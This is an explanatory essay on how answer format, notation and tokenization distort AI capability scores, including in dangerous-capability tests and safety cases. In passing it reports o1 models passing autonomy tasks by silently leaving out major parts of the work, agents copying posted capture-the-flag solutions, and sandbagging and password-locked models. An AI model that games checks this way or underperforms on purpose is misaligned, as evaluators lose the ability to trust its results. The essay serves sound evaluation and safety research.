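It also helps to look at where the errors fall. GPT-3.5's errors on long sums, for example, clustered at the fourth digit, where the chunks stop lining up. However, a lack of understanding can produce predictable errors too. A model that answers 62 to 27 + 35 in base 9 makes the mistake we would expect from decimal habits, but a student who has no idea what base 9 is would make it too. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, accuracy on odd numbers in bases 8 and 16 fell as the longest run of digits that could pass on a carry grew. The base predicted these errors, but the calculation was harder for the numbers with longer runs.

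Sometimes a model can remove the obstacle itself, as GPT-3.5 did by adding commas once examples had shown it how. A failure to do so is harder to interpret, because a model may not use a method it is capable of using. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked small reasoning models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" By default, the models mostly worked straight to an answer without checking it. Forcing them to begin with a word such as "Okay" led to longer reasoning with more checks and raised performance by up to 60%.

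Asking GPT-4 for longer working lowered its base-8 score from 82.3% to 60.2%, so longer working doesn't always help. When it does help, the gain may come from having more room to calculate or catch mistakes rather than from a better representation.

A useful control is to apply the same fix to problems that lack the obstacle. If the fix helps there too, it probably does more than remove the obstacle. Commas hardly helped GPT-3.5 when the answer was as long as one of the addends, but the model already got about 94% of those sums right, so it could have gained at most about six percentage points. A tester would need harder sums of the same kind to be sure whether commas help with them.

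Base 9 allows a similar control, because some sums look identical in base 9 and base 10. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both, since neither column carries. If solved examples improved only the sums that do carry, they would probably be helping with the change of base. If they improved both kinds of sum equally, they might only be showing the model how to lay out its answer.

### What the score is supposed to show

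People can agree on all this evidence and still disagree about whether a model "can do" base-9 addition, because they mean different things by "can do".

| Claim | What to measure | What a failure in one format shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it at its best | The best result across fair formats, with as much help as the claim allows | Little, if the model succeeds in another format |
| The model usually does it | Average accuracy in the formats people actually use | A problem in proportion to how common the format is |
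| The model understands it | Accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar formats, with any new rules explained | Some evidence against understanding, once other explanations are ruled out |

For the first claim, letting a model try many times makes sense because a single attempt can badly underrate what it can produce. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, one of the small models that Liu and colleagues tested, got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts.

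Repeated attempts can also make guessing look like ability. If GPT-3.5 had a one-in-ten chance of guessing the fourth digit of a long sum and made a fresh guess each time, 32 attempts would include at least one correct answer in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.9³²). Guessing matters less if someone can recognise the right answer, but a correct guess still doesn't show that the model can work out the fourth digit.

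Best and typical performance can even move in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues found that as they trained small models on worked solutions, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but the share of problems the models solved at least once in many attempts rose and then fell, apparently because the models committed to one approach too early. Starting the answers with different likely first words recovered much of the loss, so the models could still use the other approaches but had become less likely to. Whether training made them better or worse depends on which of the first two claims one cares about.

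To estimate typical performance, the tester has to know how often each format occurs. If 30% of a company's long sums have commas, GPT-3.5's scores of 97.8% with commas and 75.6% without suggest an accuracy of about 82% on that company's sums (0.3 × 97.8 + 0.7 × 75.6). Failures in base 9 would hardly affect such an average because few people use it, but failures in base 16 could matter to programmers.

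Claims about understanding need the most evidence. Lin argues that more ambitious claims should require stronger evidence. Someone who uses a model to classify text may only need to know that it is accurate and reliable, but someone who says it has a psychological trait needs evidence that the test measures that trait in a machine. He describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. The new labels did not change any rules, so the original answers are hard to defend as evidence of moral principles.

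The base-9 results are less damaging. They are evidence against the claim that GPT-4 had an addition method it could apply in any base once told which base to use. But they are very weak evidence against the claim that it could add, and its score of 88.4% after 16 examples suggests that it could adapt much of what it knew.

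## Format effects in dangerous-capability tests

In a test of a dangerous ability, the model's best performance matters most. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into computer systems learns little from its average score across several formats, because an attacker needs only one format that works. Developers therefore set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require added safeguards, and test whether their models reach them.

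### From a score to a decision

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spell out how a test can support a decision to release a model. A *safety case* is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, which industries such as aviation and nuclear energy already use. The template covers one kind of argument, that a model could not do serious harm through cyberattacks even if it had no safeguards:

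1. Testers choose a *risk model*, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical skills wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. They choose *proxy tasks*, which are practical to run and should predict the dangerous ability. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
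3. They set a threshold for these tasks, ideally by measuring how well people at different levels of skill do on them. The model must not raise the unskilled attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. They run the tests. If the scores stay below the threshold, they conclude that the model can't give this kind of help.

The last step is valid only if elicitation, through better prompts, tools or further training, has brought out what the model can do. A format effect can invalidate this step, because a low score in an awkward format may be weak evidence about the ability.

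A high score needs less supporting evidence than a low one, because a model that solves the tasks in one format without luck or cheating can solve them. A failure shows only that what the testers tried did not work.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. If a score is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and if it publishes the model's weights, it can't take back the copies. If a score is too high, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need, and the model may refuse biologists' legitimate questions. These harms are real, but the developer can usually undo them.

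If missing a dangerous ability would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, it makes sense to add them whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The figure of 20 is hypothetical, and people disagree about the real one, but any large ratio means that testers need strong evidence before they rule an ability out.

Some developers have acted while unsure whether their models had dangerous capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its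 critical level for helping novices do harm within months. Under this approach, a low score matters only to the extent that it helps rule out the capability.

### Low scores with fixable causes

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores misrepresented what agents could do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The table lists four cases in which the score was too low.

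| Test | What lowered the score | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | The scorer accepted too narrow a range of numbers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| HCAST (software and research tasks) | A bug in the scoring | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| A cybersecurity test | Missing Python packages | Installing them raised performance by 10% |
| Another cybersecurity test | The model refused or quietly stopped trying | Size not given |

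Only the first case is close to a format effect in the strict sense, since the scorer rejected some correct answers for not matching the key exactly, but it comes from an ordinary benchmark. The two cybersecurity cases come from dangerous-capability tests but have other causes. All four cases would weaken an argument that a model is incapable, because the model could have done better without learning anything new.

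OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) shows more clearly how much refusals can lower scores. In a test of manipulation, a model played a con artist who tried to get money from another model. OpenAI's o1-preview received a payment in 25.8% of 1,000 conversations before safety training and 11.6% after it. For the smaller o1-mini, the share fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to refusals. Someone who saw only the 0.7% might think o1-mini was bad at persuasion, when it had mostly declined to take part.

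The largest format effects in earlier sections come from arithmetic, chemistry and general science questions, so applying them to dangerous-capability tests requires an inference. For example, GPT-5 was much better at writing molecules in MolJSON than in SMILES, so a test of dangerous chemistry that accepted only SMILES might underestimate a model's ability. The notation would matter less if most of the difficulty lay in planning laboratory work.

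### Spurious and real failures

If testers blamed every failure on the test, no failure would count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has published guidelines that divide failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers should do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model doesn't follow a simple answer format, or refuses for ethical reasons | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
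| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repair it, or try to fix it beforehand and leave what remains |

A failure is spurious if a small amount of training, a change to the surrounding program or a bug fix would remove it. The same fix should work for nearly all tasks. METR's other signs are that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot the problem, and that it should recur in the same direction. For example, testers can correct a model that always underestimates how hard a task is, but errors in both directions probably reflect poor judgement.

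The procedure uses two sets of tasks. On a development set, testers look for the most important causes of failure and try to remove them, including those that reflect real limits in the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate test set and repair only the failures that the rules allow. If they have several versions of the model or its surrounding program, they should use the one that performs best.

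METR describes all this as informed guesswork and has not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. Failures caused by token boundaries, for example, could be misclassified. The guidelines class difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the task makes it unavoidable. GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digits would therefore have counted as real, because each one looks like an ordinary arithmetic mistake, yet adding commas to the numbers removed most of them. Whether a failure has an "obvious fix" depends partly on whether the tester knows about the fix.

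METR's *Resources* acknowledges that its protocol may underestimate a model if testers misclassify a failure, or if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. The protocol may also overestimate a model if testers treat a real weakness as spurious.

METR found that the 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested on autonomy and AI research tasks, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the program surrounding the models had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The testers judged about 70% of the failures they observed in an early o1 model to be spurious, but their criteria were broad, and experience with previous models suggested that a small amount of effort would fix only about half of such failures.

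The difference between those two shares could decide the result of a threshold test. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and 28 of its 40 failures are spurious. Its score would be 88% if testers counted all 28 as successes, but 74% if they fixed only the easier 14 and the model then solved all of them. Even 74% may be too high, because a model that gets past one obstacle can still fail at the next.

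### What the logs can settle

Sorting failures requires reading the agent's *log*, which contains its instructions, reasoning and actions, the results of those actions, and the scoring. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluations of agents aren't credible without log analysis, and demonstrate it on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated conversations with airline customers.

A review found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, some instructions were ambiguous, and some database entries or scoring rules were wrong. The original score was the share of tasks an agent would solve in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

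The agents reliably solved about ten tasks both before and after the correction, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10. Their score doubled because the correction removed tasks they almost never solved reliably. This reading fits the numbers better than Kirgis and colleagues' broader conclusion that the original test missed about half of the agents' capability. We don't know how many of the removed tasks the agents would have solved in a repaired version.

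The search was also limited to errors that lowered scores, because it began with tasks that had success rates below 5% and the automated check examined only failed runs. This would suit a tester who wanted to be sure that a model was incapable, but it is less suitable for estimating how capable the model is.

People still had to check the results. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and nine that they considered sound. A separate team that had validated the same benchmark by hand agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

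Reading logs can also reveal scores that are too high. According to OpenAI's report on o1-preview and o1-mini, the models occasionally passed the automatic scoring on two demanding autonomy tasks. Testers who read those runs found that the models had silently left out major parts of the work, in some cases by running an easier AI model than the one the task specified. OpenAI therefore did not count the passes. In a capture-the-flag benchmark described by Kirgis and colleagues, agents found the hidden strings in solutions that people had posted online.

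The test is supposed to predict what would happen with new targets, for which nobody has posted instructions. It therefore matters whether a model broke into the test system through skill or by finding instructions online. An attacker wouldn't care about this difference when targeting systems whose weaknesses are already public.

Better benchmarks might leave fewer errors to find, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers would still need to analyze logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will take in a long task. They accept that judge models make mistakes and that reading long logs is expensive, but point out that a judge reads a log only a few times, while the agent has to call a model at every step. Testers may therefore learn more from reading a few logs closely than from another round of runs.

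Logs are most useful for detecting format effects in the model's answer. A reader can see, for example, that the model found the right number but put it in the wrong field. Ordinary logs don't show token boundaries, so a tester who suspects that these affected the result has to rerun the task with the input written or split differently.

### Right answers without the questions

WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote them to test biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The set is a proxy for a dangerous ability and does not test whether anyone could carry out an attack. Researchers often use it to check whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model.

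Always picking the longest option would get 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues looked for further clues by giving three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.81% of the set. If they had guessed at random, we would expect about 20 such questions. If their correct answers were independent, we would expect about 179 at the accuracies they achieved, so the models must have been using many of the same clues.

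O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving 868. They then tested three models that they had trained themselves, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They had trained one on ordinary text. For the other two, they had filtered out documents related to biological threats, using a strong filter for one model and a weaker filter for the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

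| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weaker filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

The unfiltered model's score fell by almost ten percentage points. Corrected for random guessing, the share of questions it could answer fell from 37% to 24%. The answer format alone could have put this model above a hypothetical 50% threshold on the full set.

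The reduced set has fewer clues than the original, but some remain. Based on the published figures, OLMo 2 would score about 27% on the 868 remaining items without seeing the questions, and Llama 4 Scout about 29%. Both scores are close to guessing, but Llama 3.3 would still score about 34%.

Removing the 405 questions may also have removed some that test real knowledge. If only one of four options is a true statement, a model that knows the biology can choose it without seeing the question. The scores suggest that this happened, because the unfiltered model was 24 points ahead of the model with the strong filter on the removed questions but less than nine points ahead on the rest. If the clues had been purely a matter of length or style, knowledge of biology should have made less difference on the removed questions. A low score on the reduced set is therefore partly due to harder questions.

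Another version of the test shows the model only the question and takes as its answer whichever of the four options has the highest log-likelihood, adjusted for length. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that made no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "both A and C". On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The choice of version affects which safeguard looks better. The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge better on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering suppressed it better on the questions without options.

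The filter might have removed multiple-choice examples along with the biology, leaving the filtered model with less practice with the format. As a control, they also trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that did not contain the filtered material. Both improved by only about two points on the reduced set, and the filtered model remained well behind. Lack of practice with the format therefore can't explain most of the difference.

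### What guidance asks of testers

The safety-case template calls for more than a single run with a standard prompt. Limited effort may be enough if the risk model assumes an unskilled attacker, but if it assumes a well-equipped attacker, testers should use the best known methods. These include repeated work on prompts, tools, agent programs and further training until no spurious failures remain and more effort brings little improvement. An independent reviewer should be able to read the logs and the record of this work.

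The template by Goemans and colleagues does not list notation, tokenization or answer format among the things to vary. A tester could include them under prompts, but could also follow the template and try only one notation. Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into too little effort by the testers and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. Format effects belong to the first group. They assume, without giving evidence, that these two groups cover every important source of underelicitation.

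METR's guidelines specifically mention simple formatting mistakes and say that a model should reliably follow the format of its tools before testing starts. This covers the layout of answers and commands, but it doesn't require testers to write the same problem in several notations or to split its numbers differently, although they could do both on the development set.

Both documents include measures to keep testers from stopping too early. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests having a second team try. It also suggests testing the procedure on a *password-locked* model, one that shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the testers miss this planted ability, their failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that none exists. The same method would work for formats if someone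 trained a model to solve certain tasks only when the data come in a table, then checked whether the testers discovered this.

### A threshold of 70%

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can solve at least 70% of a set of 100 tasks. Testers give the model the same tasks in five formats.

| Format | Score |
|---|---|
| Default | 63% |
| Answer in JSON | 58% |
| Thousands separators in all numbers | 66% |
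| Data in a table | 71% |
| Data in a table, with room for written working | 82% |

The conclusion depends on which score the rule uses.

| Rule | Score compared with 70% | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Default format | 63% | Below the threshold |
| Average of the five formats | 68% | Below the threshold |
| Best of the five formats | 82% | Above the threshold |

The default score of 63% is weak evidence for safety even if we ignore the other formats. With 100 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 72%, so the true accuracy could be 70%. The testers would need about 183 tasks to rule that out with the same score.

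The average has a different weakness because it depends on which formats are included. Without the JSON version, the average would be 70.5%, and the model would cross the threshold. A developer in a hurry could lower the average again by adding formats that the model handles badly. Goemans and colleagues worry about a similar incentive to choose tasks on which the model does poorly.

The best score answers the question that a threshold for misuse asks, but it tends to be too high. Every score includes some luck, and picking the highest of several also picks the luckiest. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% in all five formats. A score based on 100 tasks then has a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of five scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the truth:

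65 + 1.16 × 4.8 ≈ 70.5.

A single score would reach 70% about 17% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so about 61% of the time, and testing more formats would raise that chance further.

In practice the bias is usually smaller because the formats share the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all five scores and doesn't affect which format scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected bias falls from about 5.5 points to 2.8.

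The 82% score is unlikely to be due to luck. If the true accuracy were 70% in every format and errors were independent, the chance of at least one score that high would be about 2%. With only 50 tasks, it would be about 19%, so the size of the test matters as much as the number of formats.

The remedy is to use the first 100 tasks only to choose the format, and then test that format on new tasks. METR recommends the same division into a development set and a test set. Suppose the model solves 156 of 200 new tasks, or 78%. The confidence interval is now about 72% to 84%, and the score doesn't have the upward bias because the testers chose the format before they saw these tasks. Given this result, the developer should add the safeguards.

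If the model had scored 71% on the new tasks, the interval would run from about 65% to 77%. That result would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but it would give even less support to a claim that it hadn't. A developer more worried about missing a danger would still add the safeguards, at least until a larger test was ready.

### How many formats are worth testing

The strongest argument for testing many formats is that attackers can choose which format to use. If a model does better with tables than with paragraphs, anyone can discover this on harmless problems and then use tables for dangerous ones. Once someone posts a useful prompt online, people with little skill can copy it.

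An obvious objection is that running everything five times would take a lot of time and labour, particularly with agents that work for hours on each task. METR already calls its elicitation procedure labour-intensive, and hopes that an experienced small team could complete it within a month.

Testers could reduce the number of runs by screening formats on a smaller set of tasks first. Testing five formats on 100 tasks takes 500 runs, and confirming the result takes more. Trying all five on 40 development tasks, then testing the best two on 100 new tasks each, would take 400 runs in total, but 40 tasks may be too few to identify the right two. Testers could also screen formats on harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones and are inexpensive to run, although a format that helps with school chemistry may not help with planning an experiment.

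A developer could instead leave a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to guard against improvements that testers don't anticipate. In the example, the best format beat the default by 19 points, so a developer who tested only the default would have to treat a score of 51% as a warning. This approach would be simple, but it would produce false alarms for models that handle all formats equally well. The developer would also need to know how large the gap can get, and it varies from one model to another, as earlier sections showed.

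Another objection is that some formats are unrealistic. An attacker who uses a commercial service can write commas in a number or put data in a table, but usually can't choose how the text is split into tokens. Someone with an open model can, as Zheng and colleagues did when they regrouped Llama's digits. So custom token boundaries seem worth testing before a developer publishes a model's weights, but less so if people can only use the model through a text interface.

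Realism can also be a reason to give models more help in tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A test without documents or search tools would miss this ability. However, they point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage themselves, so the model might add little.

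Whether an attacker could tell which attempts succeeded also matters. When OpenAI tested o1-preview on coding questions from its job interviews, it counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts passed the checks. The checks were part of the question, so a candidate could have used them to pick the right attempt. In another coding test, the checks were hidden, and OpenAI mainly reported the success rate of single attempts.

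Choosing the format with the best overall score is realistic, because an attacker can learn which one works well. But counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of the five formats is realistic only if the attacker can tell which of the five answers is right. If each of five independent attempts had a 63% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, and nearly every model would cross the threshold.

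Some formats are unlikely to raise a model's best score. On a translated version of MMLU, o1-preview scored 90.8% in English and no more than 88.9% in any of the 14 other languages. A tester seeking that model's highest score would have had little reason to translate a test out of English, though a translation might still show whether its refusals worked in other languages. Testers would do better to try formats that remove a known difficulty, such as a notation that lists every bond in a molecule or an answer format with room for intermediate steps.
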